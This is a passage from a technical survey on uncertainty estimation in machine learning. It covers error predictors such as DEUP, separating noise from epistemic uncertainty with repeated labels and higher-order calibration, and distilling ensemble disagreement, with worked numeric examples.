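The inputs are still ranked correctly by risk if their losses follow the same distribution up to a scale factor. For example, if the prediction errors are normally distributed around zero everywhere, the geometric mean of the squared error is 28% of the pointwise risk at every input. The estimates themselves are still too low. Where the noise variance is 4 and the excess risk is zero, the error predictor returns about 1.1, so subtracting the noise variance gives an estimated excess risk of −2.9.

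If some inputs have mostly noise and others have mostly systematic error, those with systematic error move up the ranking. A systematic error of constant size has a constant loss, so it keeps its full value, while normally distributed noise keeps only 28%. This may help someone looking for epistemic uncertainty, but the output no longer estimates either the pointwise risk or the excess risk.

How much this matters depends on how the estimates are used. In the image experiments, Lahlou and colleagues scored only the ranking of the estimates. The functions in the optimization experiments had no noise to subtract, but the scale of the estimates mattered because the search rule used each one as a standard deviation when comparing an untried input with the best one found so far.

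One possible correction is to multiply the geometric mean by $\exp(s^2/2)$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the natural logarithms of the losses. This gives the ordinary mean if those logarithms follow a normal distribution. For the example losses of 0.01 and 1.00, it gives 1.42, nearly three times the true risk, because two equally likely values are far from a normal distribution.

The same problem affects other conversions between losses. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) considers second models that learn to predict a proxy loss, then use a fixed formula to convert the prediction into the loss of interest. One of its examples is predicting the absolute error and squaring the result. Here the absolute errors are 0.1 and 1.0, which average 0.55. Squaring that average gives 0.30, which is closer than 0.10 to the mean squared error of 0.505 but still too low.

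Lahlou and colleagues' experiment on drug combinations contains a way out, although they don't present it as one. The error predictor there outputs a variance $v$ and minimizes

$$\frac{\log v}{2} + \frac{(y - f(x))^2}{2v}$$

which is the log loss of a normal distribution, up to a constant. On average, this is lowest when $v$ equals the mean squared error, so in the example the best output is 0.505. It also penalizes misses by their ratio, so predicting twice the true risk costs the same whether the risk is 0.01 or 100. For squared errors, this seems a better choice than log targets whenever the output has to serve as an amount.

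In that experiment, the main predictor and the error predictor are two outputs of one network. The main predictor learns from only half of the training data. The error predictor learns from both halves, with a bit that marks which half each example comes from. The half that the main predictor doesn't learn from supplies out-of-sample errors, even though the two outputs share most of their parameters.

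### Earlier error predictors

The idea is much older than DEUP. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an agent with two modules, one that predicts how the environment will respond to an action and a "confidence module" that predicts the first module's error. The confidence module receives the same input, and its prediction moves a small step towards each new error, so over many visits it approaches the average error. Each error is from a prediction made before the first module learns from the new observation, as in DEUP with a growing dataset. However, the input may not be new, because the agent may return to a situation it has already learned.

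The confidence module has no stationarizing features, so its estimates lag behind as the first module improves. Schmidhuber's 1991 agent receives a reward when the predicted reliability of the first module increases. An earlier version received a reward for finding situations with large prediction errors, which drew it to the random parts of its environment, where errors stay large. The 1991 agent gets no lasting reward in a purely random situation because the error doesn't fall, so it needs no separate estimate of the noise. In a simulated world with 100 states, some of them random, the error on the predictable responses fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

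In *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, Yoo and Kweon (2019) attached a small loss-prediction module to the hidden layers of a deep network and trained the two together. The module learned from the losses on the current training batch, so its targets were training-set errors. Training the module to predict these losses with a squared-error objective failed because the losses shrink as the network trains, and the module mostly followed this decline.

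They replaced it with a loss on pairs of examples. If example $i$ has a larger true loss than example $j$, the penalty on the predicted losses $\hat l_i$ and $\hat l_j$ is

$$\max\big(0,\; \xi - (\hat l_i - \hat l_j)\big)$$

where the margin $\xi$ is 1 in their experiments. For predicted losses of 1.2 and 0.9 in the right order, the penalty is 0.7. It would be the same if both true losses were ten times smaller, so the overall decline no longer matters. In exchange, the output has no meaningful scale, and subtracting a noise estimate from it makes no sense.

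Lahlou and colleagues object that such a module learns only the error on its training data, while active learning depends on the error on other data. They are right about the size of the error, but the module's ranking of errors holds up better on new data. After the last round of labelling on CIFAR-10, Yoo and Kweon's module correctly ranked 91% of pairs of test images by error. Evidently, images that are hard for the network during training have something in common with images that it later gets wrong.

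*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) introduces ConfidNet, which also learns from the training set. Its target is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. If a classifier gives a photograph of a cat 0.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat", its apparent confidence is 0.6, but the target is 0.3. The negative logarithm of this target is the log loss, so ConfidNet predicts a transformed loss. It takes the classifier's internal features as input and minimizes the squared difference between its prediction and the target, while the classifier stays fixed.

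Corbière and colleagues also trained ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data, which made it worse at detecting mistakes in five of six settings. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the lowest confidences belong mostly to wrong predictions. For a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this score fell from 57% to 33%. The classifier was more than 97% accurate, so a held-out set of 6,000 digits contained fewer than 180 mistakes to learn from. The held-out version did very slightly better on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, where the classifier's accuracy was 96% on the training set and 66% on held-out images.

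Held-out errors have the right average, but there may be too few of them, while training-set errors are plentiful but too small. Corbière and colleagues measured only how well the scores separate right from wrong predictions, so their result doesn't support using training-set errors to estimate how large the loss is. Cross-validation, as in pre-filling, avoids much of this trade-off because it provides an out-of-sample error for every training example, but it requires training the main predictor several times.

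### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Recent variants mostly change the loss or how they split the data. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) trains a small network on a held-out 20% of the data to predict whether a classifier is wrong. The target is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, so its average is the probability of a mistake. Because the target never exceeds 1, a few huge losses can't dominate the training.

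For satellite images, *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation* (2025) trains a small loss-prediction network on top of a frozen image encoder, so training the small network can't affect the encoder. Like Yoo and Kweon, the paper uses a ranking loss, here to keep the uncertainty scores consistent between tasks whose losses have different scales.

GeoQ, the method for scientific surrogates, estimates the error at a new point by taking the observed error at the nearest training point and adding a learned correction that is never negative. The correction allows for the error growing with distance from that training point. For example, if the simulation's output changes by at most 2 units per unit of distance and the surrogate's by at most 3, the error can grow by at most 5 per unit. Such worst-case limits are usually unknown or far too cautious, so GeoQ learns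 the correction from cross-validated errors. The correction's inputs are the displacement from the nearest training point and the average distance to the 20 nearest training points.

Nguyen and colleagues train the correction to predict the 95th percentile of the growth in error instead of its mean, using a loss that penalizes an underestimate 19 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size. They assume that the simulations are deterministic, so there is no noise to subtract and all of the error is reducible in principle. A high percentile is useful as a warning, but it is not an expected loss. If losses of 0.01 and 1.00 are equally frequent, the 95th percentile is 1.00, about twice the expected loss.

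*When Alpha Breaks* (2026) adapts DEUP to a model that ranks stocks by their expected returns. The error predictor estimates the model's loss, which is the distance between a stock's predicted and actual rank. Epistemic uncertainty is estimated as this predicted loss minus a noise estimate, with negative values set to zero. The error predictor trains only on held-out errors from earlier periods, because random cross-validation would let it learn from future data. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) uses the same scheme from the twentieth period onwards, each time training the error predictor on all earlier periods.

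The later paper also notes that the error predictor learns the average loss over all the market conditions in its training data and can't detect a change in conditions that its inputs don't reveal. If the average rank error for a certain kind of stock is 0.2 in calm markets and 0.4 in turbulent ones, and three quarters of the past periods were calm, the error predictor returns 0.25 in both. That is slightly too high for calm markets and much too low for turbulent ones.

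## Separating lack of knowledge from noise with repeated labels

An error predictor estimates the whole pointwise risk, including the noise. Estimating excess risk therefore requires subtracting an estimate of the noise, and any error in that estimate carries over. The noise is hard to estimate from ordinary data, which contain only one outcome per input, but a second outcome for the same input makes it much easier.

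### Where the noise estimate comes from

Some problems, such as the function-optimization tasks of Lahlou and colleagues, have no noise. The noise estimate is then zero, so the predicted loss is the estimated excess risk.

In other problems, one can observe several outcomes for the same input. Biologists, for example, often repeat an assay and treat the variation between the replicates as noise. For squared loss, $K$ independent outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_K$ with mean $\bar y$ give this estimate of the noise variance:

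$$\frac{K}{K-1}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(y_i-\bar y)^2$$

The factor $K/(K-1)$ corrects for the outcomes lying closer to their own mean than to the true one. With two outcomes, the formula reduces to half their squared difference, $\tfrac12(y_1-y_2)^2$. For example, if two identical parcels take 2 and 6 days, the average squared deviation from their mean is 4. Multiplying by $K/(K-1) = 2$ gives 8, which equals $\tfrac12(2-6)^2$.

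If the true variance is 4, as in the earlier parcel example, this single pair is far off. But the average over many pairs is right, because the difference between two independent outcomes has mean zero and variance $2\sigma^2$. A regression model trained on pairs of $x$ and $\tfrac12(y_1-y_2)^2$ therefore learns the noise variance at each input, much as the error predictor learns the pointwise risk from single losses. This calculation doesn't use the main predictor, so the predictor's mistakes can't inflate the noise estimate, as they can when a network learns its noise variance from its own errors.

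Without a noise estimate, the predicted loss is only an upper bound on the excess risk. Lahlou and colleagues consider this good enough if the scores only have to rank inputs and the noise is about the same everywhere. If the noise varies, the ranking can be wrong. For example, a route with a noise variance of 8 and no excess risk scores 8, which is higher than the score of 7 for a route with a noise variance of 2 and an excess risk of 5. They also did not estimate the noise in their image experiments, because that would have required a study of how people disagree about the labels.

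### Negative estimates

The true excess risk is never negative, but the difference between two estimates can be. For one pair of outcomes, subtracting the noise estimate from the average loss leaves the product of the two errors:

$$\frac{(y_1-f)^2+(y_2-f)^2}{2}-\frac{(y_1-y_2)^2}{2}=(y_1-f)(y_2-f)$$

If the prediction is 5 days and the parcels take 2 and 6, the errors are −3 and 1. The average loss is 5 and the noise estimate is 8, so the difference is −3, which is the product of the errors. The difference is negative whenever the two outcomes fall on opposite sides of the prediction, but it is still correct on average. Because the outcomes are independent, the expected product is the product of the expected errors, $(\mu-f)^2$, which is 4 if the true mean is 3 days. One could train a single model on these products instead of estimating the noise separately.

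When separate models estimate the loss and the noise, each adds its own estimation error. Lahlou and colleagues show this in a noisy version of their one-dimensional example. They draw a second outcome at each training point and estimate the noise by fitting a line to half the squared difference between the two outcomes. They choose a straight line to avoid overfitting. A Gaussian process trained on out-of-sample errors predicts the total loss. Noise in the outcomes makes these errors noisier, so the error predictor needs more examples than in the noise-free version. In some places, subtracting the noise estimate from the predicted loss gives a negative uncertainty, because nothing in the training forces the result to be positive.

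They recommend clipping negative estimates at zero, perhaps with a smooth function, but clipping introduces an upward bias. If the estimates for routes with no excess risk are −1 half the time and 1 half the time, their average is 0 before clipping and 0.5 after. To estimate the average excess risk of a group of inputs, it is therefore better to average first and then clip.

### Exploration in a noisy environment

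Failing to subtract noise does the most damage when an algorithm seeks out high scores. Many reinforcement learning agents receive a bonus for reaching situations where their predictions are poor, which usually leads them to places they haven't explored. Suppose one of these places contains a television showing random static. Every frame is unpredictable, so the prediction error never falls, and the agent can keep collecting the bonus by staying in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

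Lahlou and colleagues' own exploring agent doesn't separate noise from lack of knowledge. The agent estimates the future reward of each action, and an error predictor learns the squared error of these estimates. The agent then adds a multiple of the predicted error to the action's value as a bonus, without subtracting the noise. Lahlou and colleagues tested the agent on CartPole, where it balances a pole on a moving cart. The physics of this task contain no randomness, so the experiment can't show how the bonus behaves in a noisy environment.

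Schmidhuber's 1991 agent avoids the trap because it is rewarded when its predictions improve, instead of when they are wrong. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to predict both the next observation and its variance, and sets the bonus to the squared error minus the predicted variance. In front of the static, the predicted variance comes to match the average squared error, so the bonus averages zero.

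This variance also includes error from bias, so once the variance output matches the errors, the bonus disappears even where the predictions are systematically wrong. This matters less for exploration than for uncertainty estimation, because the bonus only has to last long enough to draw the agent to new places.

A different subtraction helps choose which labelled examples to train on next. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) first train a reference model on held-out data. They then score each candidate example by the current model's loss minus the reference model's loss on the same label. They call this score, which is an approximation, the reducible holdout loss. A mislabelled example has a high loss under both models, so its score stays low.

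Squared loss shows what the subtraction achieves. If the current model predicts $f$ and the reference model predicts $g$, the expected difference between their losses is

$$(f-\mu)^2-(g-\mu)^2$$

The noise variance cancels, so it doesn't need to be estimated. With a true mean of 3 days and predictions of 5 and 3.5, the expected difference is $4-0.25=3.75$, however much delivery times on the route vary. The method therefore doesn't need repeated labels, but it does need a good reference model. If both models predict 5 days, the difference is zero for every parcel, and their shared error is mistaken for noise. The score also depends on the label, so it can't rank unlabeled inputs.

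### Why one label per input is not enough

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses a medical example to show what single labels leave out. A model looks at X-ray scans and predicts whether a doctor would say that the bone needs a cast. It predicts a 50% chance for a large group of scans, and half of the labels in that group are "cast". This could happen because every scan is ambiguous and doctors split evenly on each one, or because half of the scans clearly call for a cast and the other half clearly don't, but the model can't tell them apart.

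There is nothing left to learn in the ambiguous group, while a better model could predict every label in the mixed group with certainty. Yet if each scan has only one label, both groups produce the same data, an even mixture of "cast" and "no cast". An error predictor can't help if it can't tell the scans apart either. With "cast" coded as 1 and "no cast" as 0, a prediction of 0.5 has a squared loss of 0.25 for either label, so the error predictor's training target is 0.25 for every scan in both groups.

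A second doctor's independent opinion on each scan shows the difference, because the two doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones.

| | All scans ambiguous | Half clearly "cast", half clearly "no cast" |
|---|---|---|
| Single labels that are "cast" | 50% | 50% |
| Squared loss of a 50% prediction | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pairs of labels that differ | 50% | 0% |
| Noise (half the mean squared difference) | 0.25 | 0 |
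| Average excess risk | 0 | 0.25 |

The last row can also be computed directly as a covariance. Let $p(X)$ be the true probability of "cast" for a scan $X$ drawn at random from the group, and let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be its two labels. They are independent once the scan is fixed, so the probability that both are 1 is $p(X)^2$. Averaging over the group gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2)=\mathbb{E}[p(X)^2]-\mathbb{E}[p(X)]^2=\mathrm{Var}(p(X))$$

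For the ambiguous scans, both labels are "cast" a quarter of the time, so the covariance is $0.25-0.5^2=0$. For the mixed group, both labels are "cast" half the time, so the covariance is $0.5-0.5^2=0.25$.

If the model is calibrated, its prediction for the group is the average of $p(X)$. Under squared loss, the excess risk at one scan is the squared distance between $p(X)$ and the prediction, and its average over the group is the variance of $p(X)$. The covariance of the labels therefore equals the group's average excess risk. If the model is not calibrated, the average excess risk also includes the squared gap between the model's prediction and the group average of $p(X)$. Predicting 0.6 for either group would add 0.01.

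The result is an average over the group, and it can be wrong for every member. Suppose a fifth of the scans are ambiguous and the rest are clear, with half of the clear scans having one label and half the other. The covariance is then 0.20, and every scan receives that value, although the true excess risk is 0 for the ambiguous scans and 0.25 for the clear ones. The model would have to tell the scans apart to give more accurate estimates.

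The labels also have to be independent. If the second doctor reads the first one's report and always agrees, ambiguous scans get matching labels just as clear ones do, and the method counts noise as lack of knowledge. Independent doctors can still share a mistaken belief, in which case their labels agree and the noise estimate is zero. The method measures how far the model is from the distribution of doctors' opinions, and those opinions may be wrong about what treatment the bone needs.

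Even single labels can give a lower bound on the excess risk within a group, but an upper bound is much harder to get. If a second model finds a feature that splits the group into scans with mostly "cast" labels and scans with mostly "no cast" labels, the split proves that the first model had something to learn. Failing to find such a feature doesn't rule this out, because a better model might still find one.

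### Predicting pairs of labels

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) base a training method on the covariance. They train a network to predict both labels of an input together, using the ordinary log loss on the pair. The network's output can be read as a prediction for the first label and a prediction for the second label given the first. The first label helps to predict the second only if the network has not learned the true label distribution. They compare this to a student who peeks at someone else's answer, which improves the student's guess only if the student didn't already know the answer.

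For a label $y$, let $\hat p(y)$ be the predicted probability before seeing the other label, and $\hat p(y\mid y)$ the predicted probability after seeing that the other label is also $y$. The estimated variance of the true probability is

$$\hat V(y)=\hat p(y)\,\big(\hat p(y\mid y)-\hat p(y)\big)$$

For the mixed group of X-rays, one "cast" label makes a second one certain, so the estimate is $0.5\times(1-0.5)=0.25$. For the ambiguous group, the first label doesn't change the prediction for the second, so the estimate is zero. Only training requires two labels per scan. For a new scan, the user runs the network on the scan and then supplies a hypothetical first label.

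Johnson and colleagues prove that a network that is calibrated on pairs is also second-order calibrated, meaning that within each group of inputs the network treats alike, it correctly estimates the average of the true probabilities and their variance around that average. The estimated variance $\hat V$ also limits how often the prediction can be far off. For at most a fraction $\beta$ of the inputs, the true probability is further than $\sqrt{\hat V/\beta}$ from the prediction. If $\hat V$ is 0.0005, at least 95% of the true probabilities lie within 0.1 of the prediction. If $\hat V$ is 0.01, the margin for the same 95% grows to 0.45, so the bound is informative only when the network's predictions are close to the true probabilities.

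Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, so for two-class problems, Johnson and colleagues correct the error bars with a held-out set of labelled pairs. For each pair, they multiply the two errors, as in the calculation for the parcels, and divide by the reported variance. If the reported variances are right, these ratios average 1. If the average is 2, the reported variances are half what they should be, and the error bars have to widen. The correction works for any predictor and any data distribution, but their plotted example uses a million pairs.

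The main experiment uses CIFAR-10 photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, so the spread of human answers is approximately known for each image. Each training example came with two of these labels, chosen at random. The error on a test image was the squared gap between predicted and actual label frequencies, summed over the ten classes. The best pair predictor had an average error of 0.052, and its own estimate of that error was 0.054. An ensemble of eight networks, trained on the same labels as separate examples, was about as accurate, with an average error of 0.053. But the disagreement among its networks, which serves as its estimate of the error, was only 0.014.

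The contrast grew when more classes were added and the centre of each image was scrambled. The ensemble's gap nearly tripled to 0.148 while its disagreement stayed at 0.014. The pair predictor's gap rose to 0.150 and its estimate to 0.153. Disagreement is expected to understate the gap when the model is misspecified, and here it does so on photographs instead of in a constructed example.

Some of the pair predictors also overfitted the small dataset and produced negative variances, which a calibrated network can't produce, so Johnson and colleagues added a penalty against them. The result also depended on the architecture. A standard network gave an estimate of 0.052 for a gap of 0.068. A network designed to preserve distances between inputs, with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer, did better.

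The same idea works when the output is a sentence. In a synthetic task, a small language model learned to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with a randomly chosen true statement, for example that the digit is even or how its name is spelled. A low probability is ambiguous because a true answer can be phrased in many ways. Johnson and colleagues therefore measure confidence with the ratio $\hat p(y)/\hat p(y\mid y)$.

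Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.1 to a digit being a seven, and people choose one particular sentence about sevens 5% of the time when it is true. The model then gives this sentence a probability of 0.005. If the first answer was that sentence, the digit must be a seven, so the probability that the second answer is the same sentence rises to 0.05. The ratio of the original probability to the new one is 0.1, however rare the phrasing is. In general, for a calibrated model, the probability that a statement is false is at most one minus this ratio. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, the ratio was 0.09 for a statement that spelled out "seven" and 0.53 for the statement that the digit is even.

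Across 3,000 digits with 120 sampled statements each, the share of false statements was usually slightly below this limit. The ratio should never exceed 1, but it reached 10,000 or more for a few malformed statements. Johnson and colleagues therefore reject a statement if its ratio is far above or below 1. When the filters they tried accepted the same number of statements, this one let through about as many false statements as the others, or fewer.

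In the paper's last experiment, a model imitates experts who walk to a goal beside a frozen lake. The experts always know which patch of ice is unsafe, but the model sees it only half the time, so plain imitation would sometimes lead across the unsafe patch. The two demonstrations in each training pair share the same unsafe patch, so the first path contains information about which crossings are safe. When the patch is hidden, the filter rejects paths across the ice and keeps those around the lake. This small demonstration shows how the method treats missing information as lack of knowledge even when the model has no way to obtain it.

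### Larger snapshots

Two labels give the variance of the true probabilities within a group, but not their full distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues generalize the approach to snapshots of $k$ labels. Their predictor outputs a mixture, a list of possible label distributions with a weight for each. The right mixture puts all its weight on 50% for the ambiguous X-rays, and half on 0% and half on 100% for the mixed group. A predictor is higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs that receive a given mixture, the true label distributions occur in the proportions given by its weights.

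Under log loss, the noise estimate is the average entropy of the distributions in the mixture. If the predictor is higher-order calibrated, this estimate equals the group's average true aleatoric uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty is the mutual information, which equals the average excess risk of predicting the group's mean distribution. A Bayesian learner has the same guarantee on average, but only if its prior and noise model are right. Higher-order calibration requires no assumption about the data and also applies to ensembles and misspecified models.

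Nobody observes the true label distributions, so in practice the histogram of a snapshot is used as an estimate. A predictor that matches the histograms of $k$ labels is close to higher-order calibrated. With $c$ classes, using histograms adds an error of at most $c/(2\sqrt{k})$. This error is the summed absolute difference between matched label distributions, which can be at most 2. For two classes, the bound is 0.2 with 25 labels per input and 0.1 with 100. For ten classes and 100 labels per input, it is 0.5.

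The number of labels needed depends on the loss. Under squared loss, the noise of a yes-or-no label is $p-p^2$, and two labels are enough to estimate the averages of $p$ and $p^2$. Entropy is not a polynomial in $p$, so estimating it takes more labels. For example, two labels from a fair coin agree half of the time. Their histogram has an entropy of zero when they agree and 0.69 nats when they differ. The average is 0.35 nats, half of the true value, and the missing half would wrongly count as lack of knowledge. Ahdritz and colleagues recommend the squared-loss version for most practical purposes.

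They also give a simple way to add higher-order calibration to a finished classifier. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, they divide the images into 100 groups by predicted class and by which of ten ranges the probability of that class falls in. They then collect $k$ human labels for each image in a calibration set, turn each image's labels into a histogram, and use all the histograms in a group as the mixture for every new image that falls into that group. This doesn't change the main predictor or its accuracy.

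With two labels per calibration image, the noise estimate was off by 0.307 on average, about the same as the error of 0.308 for an ensemble of eight networks. The error fell to 0.158 with five labels, 0.088 with ten and 0.026 with fifty. The fifty-label error is somewhat too low because the reference values also come from roughly fifty labels per image, so the estimate and the reference underestimate the entropy in a similar way.

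The images with the largest share of epistemic uncertainty were mostly easy for people, but showed objects from odd angles or in tight crops. Those with the largest share of noise were mostly blurred or otherwise unclear. A few, such as one of a cat in someone's arms, looked clear, but the labellers had disagreed about them.

On about 36,000 photographs of facial expressions, the error fell from 0.615 with one label to 0.349 with two and 0.139 with four. A histogram of one label always has zero entropy, so the error of 0.615 is the average noise. Training a network directly on the snapshots gave a higher error of 0.355 with four labels, though the two methods group the images differently.

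These results are better than the theory guarantees. The guarantee for the grouping method requires more calibration inputs as the number of possible histograms grows. There are 3 possible histograms for two labels and two classes, but 92,378 for ten labels and ten classes. The CIFAR-10 experiment had only about 5,000 calibration images. Recovering the whole mixture may well require as much data as the theory says, but estimating its average entropy evidently requires far less.

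### How many pairs a check requires

Suppose a predictor reports a probability $m$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each input. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) ask how many inputs must be labelled twice to check its second-order calibration. They measure error by comparing $m$ with the average label among inputs with the same report, and $m^2+\sigma^2$ with the average product of the two labels. The second comparison works because the product of two independent yes-or-no labels for an input has expected value $p^2$, where $p$ is that input's true probability of a yes.

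Most predictors give nearly every input its own values of $m$ and $\sigma^2$, so there is no group of inputs to average over. Without further structure, the estimate can stay wrong no matter how much data is collected. Ahdritz and colleagues solve this by sorting the predictions into buckets. Ciosek and colleagues instead add a small random amount to both values before anyone uses them. This blends neighbouring predictions, so the average label changes smoothly enough with the reported values that a low-degree polynomial can describe it.

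With $n$ pairs, the error of their estimate shrinks in proportion to $\log^{3/2} n/\sqrt{n}$. They also prove that no method can guarantee a worst-case error that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, so theirs is optimal except for the logarithmic factor. Both results hold only for the perturbed predictor, so that is the one that has to be deployed. With a fixed number of buckets, the error also shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The new method is no faster, but its user chooses how much randomness to add instead of where to put the bucket boundaries.

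The fitted polynomials can also correct the predictor. In a simulation, Ciosek and colleagues trained 20 networks on 24 examples. With so little data, the variance of the networks' predictions had a correlation of just 0.10 with the true variance. A correction based on 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74.

In another simulation, the scale of the variance affected decisions even though the ranking was correct. A clinic can refer borderline patients to a panel of specialists at a cost of 0.06 per patient, which is worthwhile for patients whose condition is clear but whom the model can't classify. The uncorrected variance ranked the patients correctly but was too small, so once the clinic required an expected gain of about 0.06, it referred none of the patients who would have benefited. With the corrected variance, the clinic's decisions were close to the best possible at every threshold.

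One experiment used real votes on the sentiment of weather-related messages. The task was to find messages on which two new voters would disagree. The top 5% as ranked by the corrected scores contained 46.4 disagreements per 100, compared with 30.9 for a correction of the probability alone and 49.8 for a perfect ranking. However, Ciosek and colleagues constructed the scores so that neither $m$ nor $\sigma^2$ was informative without the other, so the experiment shows that the variance can matter but not how often it does.

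### Outcomes that happen only once

All of these methods need a second label for at least some inputs. Crowdsourcing platforms can get one by asking another person, and when a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, the larger model can supply as many labels as needed. But a patient's recovery from an illness can't be rerun to get a second outcome. Ahdritz and colleagues consider this limit inherent in the problem, since the two groups of X-rays can't be told apart from single outcomes.

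What counts as a repetition depends on the input. If the parcel company's model receives only the route and the weight class, any two parcels that share both are repeated outcomes for the same input, and the half squared difference estimates exactly the noise this model faces. Once the input includes the sender, the hour and a photograph of the parcel, no two inputs are the same. A common compromise is to pair similar inputs. If their true means are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and their noise variance is the same, the expected half squared difference is

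$$\sigma^2+\tfrac12(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2$$

Pairing a route that averages 3 days with one that averages 5 adds 2 to the noise estimate and subtracts 2 from the estimated excess risk. The error is always in this direction, so near-repetitions understate the model's lack of knowledge.

Where second labels are possible, each one uses labeling effort that could have gone to a new input. For example, ten thousand labels can cover ten thousand scans once or five thousand scans twice. Ahdritz and colleagues do not determine the best division, but their grouping method reduces this tradeoff because it trains the main predictor on single labels and needs repeated ones only for the calibration set.

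## Training on ensemble disagreement or random networks instead of errors

Some second models learn to predict a target that can be computed for any input, labelled or not, such as the disagreement among several networks. For example, a parcel still in transit has no delivery time to compare with a prediction, but the spread of five networks' predictions can be calculated immediately. Once the networks are trained, their disagreement on each input is an exact number with no outcome noise, whereas an error predictor has to average over many noisy losses. However, the second model learns to predict this disagreement, which may differ from the excess risk.

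### Copying an ensemble's variance

Lahlou and colleagues mention a 2020 method by Hu and colleagues in which a separate network learns to predict the variance of an ensemble. Training one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of others (the teacher) is called distillation. In regression, the target at $x$ is the variance $V(x)$ of the members' predictions, and a student $v$ can learn it by minimizing $(v(x)-V(x))^2$. At prediction time, one pass through the student replaces a pass through every member, but the ensemble still has to be trained.

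Lahlou and colleagues object that this method captures only in-sample error. The ensemble members have all fitted the same training examples, so they agree more closely on those examples than on new inputs, and a student that sees only training inputs learns mostly low variances. This objection applies to the choice of inputs rather than the target, so the parcel company could address it by also calculating the variance for parcels that haven't arrived yet and training the student on those.

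More inputs don't help the student detect errors that all ensemble members share. When the five networks all predict about 5 days but the true mean is 3, a perfect student returns their disagreement of 0.02, which doesn't include the shared error of two days. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) makes the same point about models that predict the energy of a group of atoms. The labels there are deterministic, so all of the error is reducible in principle, but the ensemble's variance still leaves out the shared part. A variance student can't learn that part because, unlike an error predictor, it isn't trained on the learner's losses.

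### Copying the whole distribution of predictions

In classification, distillation usually trains the student on the ensemble's average prediction. This makes the student more accurate than a single ordinary network, but it discards the disagreement between members. If one member gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the student's target is 0.5, the same as if both give it 0.5.

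*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) preserves the ensemble's disagreement by training the student to output a distribution over predictions. It uses the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities with one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ per class. The average probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters, and a larger $\alpha_0$ means less spread around that average. With two classes, the parameters (1, 1) and (10, 10) both give an average of 0.5, but the mutual information is 0.19 nats for the first and 0.02 for the second.

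For each input, the student receives the predictions $\pi^{(1)},\dots,\pi^{(M)}$ of all $M$ members and minimizes their negative log-likelihood under its Dirichlet distribution:

$$-\ln\Gamma(\alpha_0)+\sum_c\ln\Gamma(\alpha_c)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_c(\alpha_c-1)\ln\pi_c^{(m)}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The loss uses no labels. After training, a single pass gives the $\alpha_c$, and the average prediction, the noise estimate and the mutual information can be calculated from them with formulas. The ensembles in the experiments had 100 networks, so the student replaces 100 passes with one.

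Training is difficult at first because the ensemble members are nearly certain on the training data, while an untrained student puts most of its density near equal class probabilities. Malinin and colleagues therefore soften both sets of probabilities at first, then gradually remove the softening. They found this step essential on image data.

A Dirichlet distribution can't match every ensemble's predictions exactly. For the two members that predict 0.9 and 0.1, the best-fitting Dirichlet has a mutual information of 0.26 nats, compared with 0.37 for the members, because it spreads density over the values in between. In other cases the student overestimates the disagreement, because the loss heavily penalizes a low density at any member's prediction and the student tends to widen its distribution to cover them all.

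Regression needs a different distribution. If one ensemble member predicts 3 days and another 7, each with a noise variance of 1, a student that outputs a single normal distribution learns a mean of 5 and a variance of 5. Four fifths of that variance comes from disagreement, but the student's output doesn't separate it from noise. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) instead trains the student to output a distribution over both the mean and the precision, which is the inverse of the variance. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) adapts ensemble distribution distillation to tasks with many classes. *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses about 100,000 samples from a Bayesian posterior as the teacher. That is too many networks to store, so the student learns from them as the sampler produces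 them.

### How well the student follows the ensemble on unfamiliar inputs

Malinin and colleagues first tested their student on artificial data with three classes arranged in interlocking spirals. It misclassified 12.5% of the test points, compared with 12.4% for the ensemble and 13.2% for a single network. Near the training data, the student also correctly separated noise from disagreement. But in some regions far from any training point, it wrongly gave low values for epistemic uncertainty.

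The student has only seen how the ensemble behaves on familiar inputs, so its training doesn't determine what it returns on unfamiliar ones. Malinin and colleagues therefore sampled a ring of points far from the spirals, ran the ensemble on them and added the results to the training set, which hardly changed the student's accuracy. The added points need no labels, but someone has to guess which unfamiliar inputs will matter. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) likewise argues that distilling on the original training data fails to pass on the ensemble's diversity, and proposes a method that amplifies it.

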